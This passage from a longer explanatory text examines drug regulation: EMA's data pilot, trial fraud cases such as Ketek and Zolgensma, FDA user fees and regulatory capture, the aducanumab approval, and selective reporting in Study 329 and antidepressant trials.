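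In 2022 EMA began a pilot in which companies could voluntarily submit participant-level data. It surveyed those involved after the first five applications, and *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* reports the results. About 83% thought having the data from the start had helped in at least one way, for example by letting assessors answer their own questions. Of those who used the data to choose sites for inspection, 93% saw a benefit. But skills varied among the national agencies that do much of the assessment, and they needed more statistical programmers.

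By December 2025 the pilot had taken in 13 applications, and EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026) calls it successful. The pilot does seem to show that European regulators can handle the files. It is weak evidence on whether they would catch a company with something to hide, since such a company is unlikely to volunteer.

Companies will soon have to give EU regulators their raw data. The EU published a new pharmaceutical law in early December 2026, and it comes into force on 23 December, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). The compromise text that negotiators considered in February, the Council of the EU's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), requires the standard application for a new medicine to include raw data in electronic form. The regulation applies 24 months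 after it comes into force (HSF Kramer, *Overview and Legislative Timeline*, 2026), so the duty should begin in December 2028. The European Medicines Agency does not expect to reanalyse everything. Psarelli (2025), in *Submission of clinical study data at EMA*, told companies that the agency would do the fuller statistical work in selected cases, such as complex applications or companies that do not cooperate.

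### Oraflex, Ketek and Zolgensma

Eli Lilly's arthritis drug benoxaprofen went on sale in Britain in 1980 as Opren. The FDA approved it in April 1982 under the name Oraflex. In May, doctors in Belfast reported in the *British Medical Journal* that elderly patients on the drug had died with jaundice. Britain suspended sales in August, and Lilly withdrew the drug worldwide.

Lilly knew of deaths abroad before the FDA made its decision but did not report them. Reanalysing the application could not have revealed those deaths, because they weren't in it. In 1985 Lilly pleaded guilty to 25 misdemeanours over its failure to report four deaths and six illnesses, and was fined $25,000. Prosecutors did not have to prove intent for these charges. British doctors had found the danger within weeks of the American approval, but the courts took three more years to deal with the concealment.

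The FDA did find the fraud in time with Ketek, an antibiotic from Aventis. The FDA's advisers had worried in 2001 that the drug might damage the liver, so the company ran study 3014, which compared it with an older antibiotic in about 24,000 patients at some 1,800 doctors' practices. Aventis paid doctors up to $400 for each patient. Anne Kirkman-Campbell, who ran a weight-loss clinic in Alabama, enrolled about 400, more than any other doctor in the study. FDA inspectors visited her in October 2002, about three months after the company submitted the results. They found that she had invented patients, and she went to prison.

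Inspectors then visited other large sites and found serious violations there too. David Ross, a former FDA reviewer, described what happened next in *The FDA and the Case of Ketek* (2007). In January 2003 the agency presented study 3014 to its advisers without mentioning the problems, and they recommended approval. The FDA approved Ketek in 2004, and officials said they had set the study aside and relied on reports from countries where the drug was already on sale. Doctors report only some of the harms they see, so these reports are a poor substitute for a trial of 24,000 people. By mid-2006 the FDA knew of 12 cases of acute liver failure in patients on Ketek, four of them fatal. In 2007 it withdrew approval for two of the drug's three uses.

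Ann Marie Cisneros, who monitored the trial for a contractor, spotted the fraud before the inspectors did, when she visited the Alabama clinic in early 2002. She told Congress in 2008 that she, her employer and Aventis had all known something was wrong. Aventis said it had not recognised the problems as fraud. Blinding and randomisation protect trials like Study 3014 least, because 400 invented patients with healthy livers make a dangerous drug look safe.

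Zolgensma is a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that kills many babies before the age of two. Its developer, AveXis, which Novartis had bought in 2018, measured the strength of different batches by injecting them into mice. Someone manipulated some of the mouse results. AveXis learned of the allegation in March 2019 but did not tell the FDA until 28 June, after the agency had approved the drug on 24 May. FDA reviewers had not noticed the manipulation, and inspectors confirmed it only when they visited that summer.

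The FDA kept the drug on the market because the results in babies were sound and very good. The manipulated tests compared the strength of different batches, which the agency could check again. So the harm to patients was probably small. The delay is still troubling, because the company withheld the allegation for about two months while the FDA was deciding whether to approve the drug, and for another month after the approval.

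### How far inspectors reach

The health department's inspector general estimated in *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007) that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites from 2000 to 2005. The exact share was unknown because the FDA had no complete list of trials or sites. According to a later report from the same office, the FDA inspected 1.9% of American sites and 0.7% of foreign sites in 2008, although inspections had found serious problems more often at foreign sites.

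Inspectors visit a larger share of sites in trials that decide an approval. In 1997 the FDA approved 37 new drugs after inspecting trial data. Its inspectors had visited 180 American sites, about five per drug. They later visited 9 of the 153 sites in Pfizer's main covid-19 vaccine trial and 10 of the 99 in Moderna's, according to Maryanne Demasi's *FDA oversight of clinical trials is "grossly inadequate," say experts* (2022).

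If one of 153 sites had invented its data, inspectors who picked nine sites at random would have a 6% chance of picking it. If eight sites had done so, the chance of picking at least one would still be only about 39%. The FDA improves on random selection by inspecting the big sites, as it did with Ketek. This protects the main result well but is poor at finding every site that cheats. Putting the main result first is sensible when one small site can't change the answer, but less so for rare harms, where a handful of hidden cases at small clinics could matter a great deal.

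Even when inspectors find misconduct, doctors may never hear of it. For *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015), Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, searched FDA inspection documents from 1998 to 2013. The agency had blacked out so much that he often could not tell which trial a document was about. He identified 57 published trials in which inspectors had found serious violations at one or more sites, including false information in 22 of the trials. Only three of the 78 journal articles that came from those trials mentioned the problems. Seife's sample is too small and too dependent on luck to show how common misconduct is, but the omissions are still damning because the FDA already knew about the violations in every case.

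### Why first applications fail

Few of the FDA's refusals are due to fraud. Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, examined the agency's letters and internal reviews for 302 new drugs that companies first submitted from 2000 to 2012. The FDA approved half of them at the first attempt. It later approved 71 of the other 151, after a median delay of 435 days, and had not approved the remaining 80 when the study ended.

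Many of the 151 drugs had problems that came from how their trials were designed. For 24 drugs, the company had not settled on the right dose. For 20, it had chosen an endpoint that did not capture a real benefit to patients, and for 11 it had tested the drug on people unlike those who would take it. Another 17 drugs seemed to work in some trials, sites or groups of patients but not in others, a pattern reviewers can look for once they have the data. In 20 cases, the drug beat a placebo but looked too weak compared with existing treatments. Doubts about whether the drug worked were much more common among drugs that were never approved (76%) than among those approved later (39%), while doubts about safety were equally common in both groups.

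A company could have fixed many of these faults cheaply before the trial. Afterwards, the FDA can refuse to approve the drug or ask for another trial, but it can't get results for an untested dose by reanalyzing the data.

### What the checks would catch

The migraine company had five ways to bias its evidence without faking any numbers. Reanalysis and inspection work well against some of them but have little effect on others.

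| What the company does | Rerunning the analysis | Inspecting sites and sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Compares its tablet with a rival at half the usual dose | Gives the same flattering answer | Finds accurate records |
| Stops the trial when the tablet happens to be ahead | Shows an early stop | May show who had seen the results |
| Leaves out everyone who quit because of side effects | Puts them back, if the company sent their data | Finds patients missing from the data |
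| Publishes only the successful one of two trials | Covers both trials, but journal readers see one | Does not affect what the company publishes |
| Records six faints as "dizziness" | Misses them unless the individual records say more | Finds them, if the charts mention fainting and inspectors visit that site |

The half dose is the hardest to deal with. Every patient is real, every diary is accurate, and the FDA's statistician gets the same result as the company's. The FDA can see the fault in the protocol, but it will usually approve the tablet anyway if it also beat a placebo, because the law requires a drug to work but generally not to be better than its rivals. The agency can keep a misleading comparison off the label, but the company can still publish the trial in a journal.

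## From 1992: companies pay for the review of their own drugs

The FDA needs trained staff to rerun companies' analyses and inspect their trial sites, and in the 1980s it had too few. Applications were growing in number and difficulty, but the agency could hire only as many people as its annual budget from Congress allowed, according to the *Primer* from American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. By 1991 the average review took 33 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

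Long reviews can lead to deaths too. Suppose a new heart drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year. If the FDA takes 29 months to approve it instead of 12, about 1,400 people die whom the drug would have saved. Nobody can say who they were, so they get less attention than the victims of a dangerous drug. People with AIDS drew attention to the harm of waiting in 1988, when they protested outside the FDA's headquarters.

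Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), companies pay fees to the FDA. The agency spends the money on reviewing drugs and in return promises to meet deadlines.

### How the fees work

If the migraine company applies in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, it pays $4,600,753 with its application. If the FDA approves the tablet, the company also pays $416,857 a year for each strength it sells, up to five strengths. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists the exceptions, which include drugs for rare diseases and a small company's first application. The FDA keeps the application fee if it turns the drug down, but the company can reapply for the same drug without paying again.

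These sums are small for a successful drug. If sales of the tablet would reach $1 billion a year, each month of delay costs the company more than $80 million in sales, about 18 times the application fee.

The FDA aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. Congress shortened the standard deadline in 1997, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). For entirely new drugs, these periods now start after a two-month initial check. The FDA can meet the deadline by either approving or refusing a drug, and if it is late, the drug stays off the market.

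Reviews did get much faster. The average had fallen to 19 months by 2001. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gives current medians of 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones in *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), and compares them with an average of 29 months in 1992. Comparing medians with an average makes the fees look a little more effective, because a few very slow reviews can raise an average. The Chamber also reports that 70% of new medicines were approved abroad first in 1992, and that about 70% are now approved first in the United States.

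The law expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the drug industry negotiate a "commitment letter" that sets out deadlines, meetings with companies and plans for hiring. Congress must then pass a new law for the FDA to keep collecting fees.

### The capture argument

A regulator is said to be captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. Critics of the fees argue as follows:

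1. The FDA depends on the companies' money.
2. The companies that pay also negotiate the terms.
3. FDA staff therefore respond to the companies, or to the deadlines that the companies bargained for.
4. Patients come to harm as a result.

The evidence gets weaker as the argument goes on.

### How much the FDA depends on the money

Fees from drug companies paid for 7% of the FDA's drug review programme in 1993 and 78% in 2024, Eglovitch (2025) reported in *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*. Over roughly the same period, the programme grew from $135 million to $1.7 billion a year. Including its other fee programmes, the FDA gets about half its budget from industry.

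Congress tried to make sure that fees would add to public money, not replace it, by letting the FDA collect them only if Congress keeps its own funding above a set level. This seems to have worked. Judging by the figures, taxpayer funding for the programme rose from about $125 million to $375 million, or roughly a third after inflation. But the FDA could not run the programme on that money alone. In 2022 the president signed the renewal of the fee law on 30 September, the last day of the old law.

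No single company has much financial influence over the FDA. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* reports $1.5 billion in base revenue for 2027. One application fee is about 0.3% of that, and the company owes the fee whatever the FDA decides. An extra approval also adds little to the FDA's revenue, even though companies pay yearly fees only for approved products. The FDA sets its fees to reach a revenue target, so another approved product mostly lowers what other companies pay. The agency therefore needs the industry as a whole to keep paying, and Congress to keep renewing the law, but its funding doesn't depend on any particular approval.

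### Who sets the terms

The FDA has to consult patient and consumer groups every month during the negotiations, but these groups don't take part in the bargaining. The FDA's log, *PDUFA VIII*, lists more than 50 sessions with industry between November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with everyone else. In its *Comments to the FDA about the Eighth Reauthorization*, the consumer group Public Citizen asked for an equal place in the negotiations.

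The renewal also gives industry a chance to ask for other changes, because Congress can't easily let the bill fail. The 1997 law that renewed the fees also let the FDA accept a single pivotal trial with confirmatory evidence.

Companies don't get everything they ask for, though. In the latest talks, they wanted the FDA to streamline its review of applications to begin human trials, but the agency refused to negotiate on this, according to American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII* (2026). They also questioned why spending on FDA salaries had risen in a year of staff cuts (Eglovitch 2026, in *PDUFA VIII*). That is a reasonable question from companies that pay the fees, but no one at the talks represented taxpayers and could ask what the money had done for patients.

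### Do reviewers respond to deadlines or to companies?

Reviewers respond to deadlines. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that the FDA's decisions cluster just before them. The pattern isn't unique to fee systems or to the United States. Across the US, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, almost 19% of drug approvals come in December, more than twice the share of any other month.

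A reviewer might also be lenient with a company in the hope of a job there. *Future jobs of FDA's haematology-oncology reviewers* (Bien and Prasad, 2016) traced 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs from 2001 to 2010. Of the 26 who had left the FDA, 15 later worked for or advised drug companies. In 2018 Charles Piller of *Science* looked at 16 medical reviewers who had worked on 28 successful applications and then left the agency. Eleven of them were working for or advising companies they had recently regulated. Senior officials also move to drug companies. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the FDA's main drug centre, left in January 2025 and became Pfizer's chief medical officer the next month.

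None of this shows that the reviewers were lenient. Companies want people who know how the FDA makes decisions, and a reviewer can show that knowledge by being strict. Piller's sample contained only approved drugs, so it could not show whether companies were less keen to hire reviewers who had rejected their drugs. The best evidence that future jobs affect decisions comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. The effect may well be smaller at the FDA, because a patent examiner works largely alone, whereas a team and then a senior official review a drug application. In any case, ending the fees would not stop companies from hiring reviewers.

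### Are patients worse off?

The best-known study is *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008). They used approval times for new drugs going back to 1950 to see what changed once the FDA had deadlines. Their main result, as reported by the trade magazine MM+M, was that 14% of the 97 drugs the FDA had approved since 1993 in the last two months before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 other drugs.

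FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study had misclassified some drugs, and that the difference was not statistically significant when they used the agency's own records. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data but said the pattern still held. The original percentages come to about 14 drugs in one group and six or seven in the other. If wrong dates had put five of those 14 in the wrong group, chance could easily explain the difference.

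Later work supports Carpenter. The 2012 study also linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Drugs approved close to the deadline had about 1.9 times the rate of later withdrawals, serious warnings and safety alerts.

Deadlines may not have caused all of this. Reviewers can approve an easy drug early, so the drugs still waiting near the deadline tend to be the doubtful ones. This fits the finding by Downing's team that drugs approved in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of safety problems. But by the same reasoning, the drugs that took longest should be the most doubtful, and Carpenter's comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline. It seems most likely that rushing does some harm at the end of difficult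 reviews, but less than the raw numbers suggest.

That harm has to be weighed against the benefit of getting good drugs sooner. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster reviews under the fee law had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its upper limit for the harm was 56,000 years, based on the drugs that companies had submitted under the fee law and later withdrawn for safety reasons.

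Even their lowest estimate of the benefit is two and a half times the harm, but the two figures are less comparable than they look. The researchers calculated the benefit in money, from sales, and then converted it into years of life. This assumes that a drug which sells well is worth having, which is in doubt when the evidence for it is weak. The harm figure leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. Still, the estimates would have to be badly wrong for a return to 30-month reviews to look attractive.

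The FDA may not need the fees to review drugs that quickly. *Approval Times For New Drugs* (Carpenter and three colleagues, 2003) found that reviews got faster as the FDA hired more staff, and that it made little difference who paid them.

### Aducanumab

The FDA's 2021 approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is the strongest evidence against the view that the agency is independent of companies. The drug is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease.

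Biogen ran two identical pivotal trials, each with about 1,640 patients. In March 2019 it stopped both because an interim analysis predicted failure. When more data came in, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, the high dose did very slightly worse than placebo.

The FDA and Biogen then worked together to interpret the data. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, a 2022 report by the staff of two US House committees, counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between them in a year. It could not give a full total because the FDA had not kept proper records. The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the agency's outside advisers. An FDA statistician disagreed with it and set out the case against the drug.

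When the advisers met in November 2020, ten of the eleven who voted said the successful trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain. Several thought the agency had been too friendly with the company, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*.

In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, by a different route called accelerated approval. The agency created this route in 1992, with AIDS in mind, for serious diseases without good treatments. It lets a company use a surrogate endpoint, an indirect measure such as a blood test or scan that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, instead of showing that patients feel better, function better or live longer. The company must then confirm the benefit in a later trial.

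Surrogates let patients have a drug years earlier, but they can mislead. In a trial reported in 1989, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack more than doubled the death rate. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs at least five years after their accelerated approval and found that fewer than half had been shown to help patients live longer or better.

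The surrogate for aducanumab was amyloid on brain scans. The FDA had told its advisers that it was not using amyloid as a surrogate, so they never voted on it. Three of them resigned. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year, Medicare would pay only for patients in clinical trials, and few people took the drug. The European Medicines Agency's experts recommended refusing it. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would give up the drug and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit.

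The FDA, its advisers and the public all knew about the failed trial, and Biogen had not hidden anything, so better inspections or more data would not have helped. The argument was about how to interpret one successful trial and one failed one, and the officials who decided had spent a year working on that question with the company.

It is less clear that the fees were to blame. Biogen's application fee was about $2.9 million, and the FDA would have kept it even if it had refused the drug. Fees also help pay the FDA's statisticians, one of whom opposed the drug. Patient groups had pressed hard for approval, and some officials believed that the successful trial was the one to trust. But the fee agreements do pay for frequent meetings between companies and reviewers. These meetings can improve a trial before it starts, but they are riskier once the results are in, because reviewers who have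 helped build a company's case may find it hard to judge that case impartially.

Later trials gave some support to the FDA's reasoning. In its review, the agency had cited early data on two similar antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab. Both later slowed decline modestly in large trials, and the FDA gave them full approval, so removing amyloid may help a little. But the FDA did not have those results in 2021, and they don't show that aducanumab worked.

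### The terms proposed for 2028 to 2032

The current fee law expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA and industry finished their talks on its renewal in May 2026, and the agency published the proposed terms in August. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, described the deal as the first in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper, with less hiring, than the one before.

The review deadlines would stay the same (Eglovitch, 2026, *PDUFA VIII*). Base revenue would fall by $48.3 million, or about 3% (Akin, 2026, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*). The FDA would also set money aside to rebuild its review staff to its 2025 level. It admits to "high attrition" under the present agreement (Brossi, Werner and Klock, 2026, *FDA Releases Draft GDUFA, PDUFA Commitment Letters*).

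The two sides disagreed most over the Trump administration's "America First" proposals, and by March 2026 they had reached an impasse (Gingery (2026), in *PDUFA VIII Negotiators Reach ‘Impasse’ On America First Proposal*). In the final terms, a company would pay half the application fee if it had run at least one phase 1 trial in the United States, and only American companies could claim the small-business waiver. At current rates the discount is worth $2.3 million, which seems too little to change where many companies run their trials.

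Two other changes matter more for the quality of reviews. The FDA would give priority to companies' questions about the protocols of pivotal trials, which is the right time to catch a bad dose or endpoint. And if inspectors found problems at a drug factory, the FDA could extend its deadline once, by three months, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The proposal adds no similar extension for reviewers who have doubts about the trial data.

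An outside contractor would also study how to reduce the number of refusals (called complete response letters), missed deadlines and extensions. Refusals could fall because companies fixed their factories sooner or submitted better trials, which would be good, or because the FDA lowered its standards. A count of refusals would not distinguish between these causes.

Patient and consumer groups raised this kind of worry at a meeting in April. According to the minutes (FDA, 2026), they wanted measures of whether the fees were producing safer drugs, and feared that the emphasis on speed would overshadow safety. They also objected that independent researchers could not attend meetings where the FDA and companies would discuss the safety of drugs already on sale. Public Citizen had earlier suggested measures, including the health gained or lost from recent approvals and how often the FDA's leaders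 overruled its scientists. The published terms provide for studies of how the review process performs, but no measure of patients' health.

The FDA must send Congress its final recommendations on renewing the fees by 15 January 2027. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, but a senior FDA official did not expect this to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. Health officials, as well as consumer groups, have criticized the fees. Grace Graham, a deputy FDA commissioner, echoed complaints by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and called for reform to secure public trust, while the Democratic congressman Jake Auchincloss defended the fees as effective (Citeline's *Debate On FDA User Fee Reauthorization Begins To Take Shape*).

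### Europe, Britain and the alternatives

European regulators rely on fees even more than the FDA does. Maryanne Demasi's *From FDA to MHRA* (2022) put industry's share of the budget at 89% for the European Medicines Agency and 86% for Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. Yet the European agency's experts turned down aducanumab. One drug proves little, but it suggests that industry's share of a regulator's budget is a poor guide to how lenient the regulator will be.

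The terms of payment may matter more. EU legislation sets the European agency's fees, and the British government sets its regulator's fees to cover costs. Neither has to renegotiate a package of fees and deadlines with companies every five years. The European agency has 210 days to assess a drug, but the clock stops while the company answers questions, so a slow answer doesn't reduce the time assessors have. But many medicines in Europe go through national agencies instead, and the company can often choose which country's agency leads the work and earns the fee. That gives an agency a more direct reason to please an applicant than anything in the American system.

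Public Citizen wants Congress to replace nearly all the fees with public money. At 2024 levels, that would cost about $1.3 billion a year, or $4 for each American. Public funding would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, and if Carpenter's 2003 study is right, reviews need not slow down. But Congress might fail to keep paying, as it did before 1992. Public funding also wouldn't stop reviewers from taking jobs in industry or working too closely with a company on a particular drug.

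Congress could keep the fees but change the conditions attached to them. Giving patients and independent scientists a place in the negotiations would cost almost nothing, though some patient groups want faster approvals as much as companies do. Letting reviewers extend a deadline when they have serious doubts about a drug's safety would address the harm with the best evidence. The FDA would have to limit these extensions and explain each one, or the old delays could return.

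Public Citizen also proposes a firewall between the staff who advise a company before it applies and those who judge the application. This proposal comes closest to addressing what went wrong with aducanumab. It would cost more, and companies would complain, with some reason, if one team approved a trial's design and another rejected it. Separation wouldn't be enough by itself. The FDA's statisticians already work in their own office, and when one of them argued against aducanumab, more senior officials approved it anyway.

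## 1998 to 2007: harms and failed trials that doctors did not hear about

Everyone involved in the decision on aducanumab knew that one of its two trials had failed. Around 2000, doctors who prescribed an antidepressant or a painkiller often couldn't have known that a trial of the drug had failed, because the company, and sometimes the FDA, had results that no journal had published.

### Study 329

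In 1994 SmithKline Beecham, which became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in 2000, began testing its antidepressant paroxetine on teenagers. The company already sold the drug to adults as Paxil or Seroxat. The trial, Study 329, randomly assigned 275 people aged 12 to 18 with major depression to paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. Treatment lasted eight weeks, and doctors scored each patient's depression on the Hamilton scale, where a higher score means worse depression.

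The protocol named two main endpoints. One was the average fall in the score, and the planners wanted a difference of 4 points, which they thought large enough to matter to patients. The other was the share of patients who responded, meaning that their score at least halved or fell to 8 or below. Paroxetine did not beat placebo significantly on either. Keller, Ryan and colleagues published the results in a 2001 journal article, *Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression*, and concluded that the drug was "generally well tolerated and effective".

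| Outcome after eight weeks | Paroxetine | Placebo | Chance of such a gap if the drug did nothing | In the protocol? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in Hamilton score | 10.7 | 9.1 | 13% | Main endpoint |
| Score halved, or 8 or below | 66.7% | 55.2% | 11% | Main endpoint |
| Score 8 or below | 63.3% | 46.0% | 2% | No |
| Doctor rates patient much or very much improved | 65.6% | 48.3% | 2% | No |
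| Depressed mood, one item on the Hamilton scale | 0.99 | 1.53 | 0.1% | No |
| Depressed mood, one item from an interview | 2.37 | 2.90 | 5% | No |

The article's summary listed the four successes and left out the failures on the two main endpoints. In the text, Keller and colleagues counted "response" among the successes and called it the primary outcome, but the significant result was for the narrower measure, a score of 8 or below. A careful reader could find both failures in a table.

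*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial and found that the four successful outcomes were not in the protocol. The company's own report said they were part of an analysis plan drawn up about two months before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. The researchers repeatedly asked GSK for that plan but never received it. They also found that the company had compared the drugs with placebo on 28 outcomes. If those outcomes were unrelated, a useless drug would have about a 50% chance of looking significantly better than placebo on at least one. Measures of depression overlap, so the true chance is lower, but the overlap also means that a single lucky result can show up on several measures at once.

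Paroxetine did come out slightly ahead on every depression measure in the article, so it would have been fair to call the trial a hint worth following up. Two of the psychiatrists who signed the article later described the result in similar terms under oath, one calling it a "signal" and the other "suggestive", according to *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (Murgatroyd, 2025), a lawsuit by a lawyer who had represented families of young Paxil users. GSK has maintained that the article reflected its authors' honest views.

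The account of harms was worse. Eleven patients on paroxetine had serious adverse events, compared with two on placebo. Five of the eleven had suicidal thoughts or had made suicidal gestures, but the article's table of side effects put these under "emotional lability", which sounds like moodiness. The eleven patients' doctors blamed paroxetine for only one event, a headache. The company's full report listed seven suicidal patients on paroxetine and one on placebo, while Le Noury and colleagues counted 11 on paroxetine and two on placebo. The migraine company had used the same trick when it filed faints under "dizziness", but here the danger to patients was far greater.

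In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 trials of antidepressants in young people and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those on the drugs and 2% of those on placebo. There were no suicides. The agency then put its strongest type of warning on the drugs. A commentary called *Antidepressants in paediatric depression* cautions that most trials recorded these events only when a patient happened to mention them, and that patients with side effects may talk to their doctors more. One of the few trials that systematically questioned every patient found no difference between two other antidepressants and placebo. The size of the risk is still uncertain, but doctors needed to know that there might be one.

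### What the company knew

An internal company memo acknowledged that paroxetine had failed on the main measures in both Study 329 and a second trial, Study 377, according to ABC News' *Drug Maker Withheld Paxil Study Data*. The 1998 memo advised against seeking approval for the drug in depressed teenagers, because regulators would probably refuse. The Canadian medical journal CMAJ (2004) reported that the memo also advised the company to "effectively manage the dissemination of these data" to limit any commercial damage.

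In November 1998, SmithKline Beecham finished *A Double-blind, Multicentre Placebo Controlled Study of Paroxetine in Adolescents*, its internal report on Study 377. The results did not appear in a journal until 2006, when *An international, multicenter, placebo-controlled trial of paroxetine in adolescents* reported no significant difference from placebo on either main endpoint. A third trial ran from 2000 to 2001, and its results also came out in 2006, in *Paroxetine treatment in children and adolescents with major depressive disorder*. For five years, doctors could read about only one of the three trials, in a paper that presented it as a success.

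In August 2001 GSK's marketing team sent copies of that article to about 2,000 sales representatives with a note calling Paxil "truly a REMARKABLE product", according to Murgatroyd's complaint, which draws on a Justice Department investigation. The FDA had never approved Paxil for teenagers, but American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses. The complaint also quotes an October 2002 letter in which the FDA told GSK that all three trials had failed to show a benefit. The agency did not publicly advise against using the drug in young people until June 2003.

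At first the company kept the bad results to itself. The regulator knew about them by October 2002, but doctors did not learn of them for another eight months. Inspecting the trial sites more closely would have helped little, because the patients were real and the scores were accurate.

In 2004 the New York Attorney General, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for "repeated and persistent fraud", alleging that it had concealed what it knew about paroxetine in children. GSK settled within three months for $2.5 million and agreed to put summaries of its trials online. In 2012 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle a larger federal case about several drugs. The charges included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents and helping to prepare a misleading journal article.

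The journal left the article unmarked for another 13 years. By then other papers had cited it 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*. Murgatroyd sued the journal's owner and its publisher on 8 September 2025 to force a retraction. On 30 September the journal attached an expression of concern, a notice that the article is under review, but did not describe the concerns. A judge dismissed the suit on 24 March 2026 because a journal article is not the kind of consumer product covered by the law used in the suit. Murgatroyd may try again on other grounds. The journal had not announced the result of its review when Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) appeared in April.

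### Seventy-four trials of antidepressants

Study 329 might have been an unusually bad case. Finding out how common such reporting was required a complete list of trials, including unpublished ones. The FDA has such a list for every drug it approves, because a company must tell the agency in advance about each trial it means to use in an application, and must then report the results using the methods it named.

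Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants that it had approved for adults. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. They then searched for a journal article on each trial and compared the article's most prominent result with the FDA's verdict on the trial.

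| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as a success | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials successful. In the journals, 48 of the 51 published trials, or 94%, appeared successful. Eleven of those 48 had failed on their main endpoint or had unclear results. Nine of the 11 articles left out the failed main result, and the other two gave more prominence to other results. For each of the 12 drugs, companies or researchers had left at least one trial unpublished or had published a trial as a success when the FDA disagreed.

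This made the drugs look more effective than they were. Researchers often express a drug's benefit as an effect size, the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by how widely patients' scores vary. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. If scores typically vary by 8 points on the Hamilton scale, as they did in Study 329, that is a benefit of about 3.3 points instead of 2.5. For individual drugs, the effect size in the journals was 11% to 69% higher.

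The full data still favoured the drugs over placebo, and the interval around 0.31 was narrow (0.27 to 0.35), so they don't show that antidepressants are ineffective. But a modest benefit is less likely to justify treatment for a patient who has bad side effects or mild depression, and doctors were weighing that decision with a figure that was too high. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the failed trials or journals had rejected them. Rejection by journals can't be the whole explanation, though, because it wouldn't cause an author to swap one endpoint for another.

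Here the regulator had evidence that doctors lacked. In principle, a doctor could have asked the FDA for its reviews. The reviews of the four newer drugs were on its website, but the researchers got the other eight from colleagues who had used the Freedom of Information Act.

Journal articles also left out harms. *Duty to Warn*, an article defending the FDA's warning on antidepressants, cites a comparison of company registries with journal articles for 142 trials of six psychiatric drugs. The journal articles omitted 62% of the deaths and 53% of the suicides. Some of those deaths may have been unrelated to treatment, but readers of the articles could not check.

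The reporting has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis for four antidepressants that the FDA approved from 2008 to 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Trials without a positive result that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
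| Effect size in FDA data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

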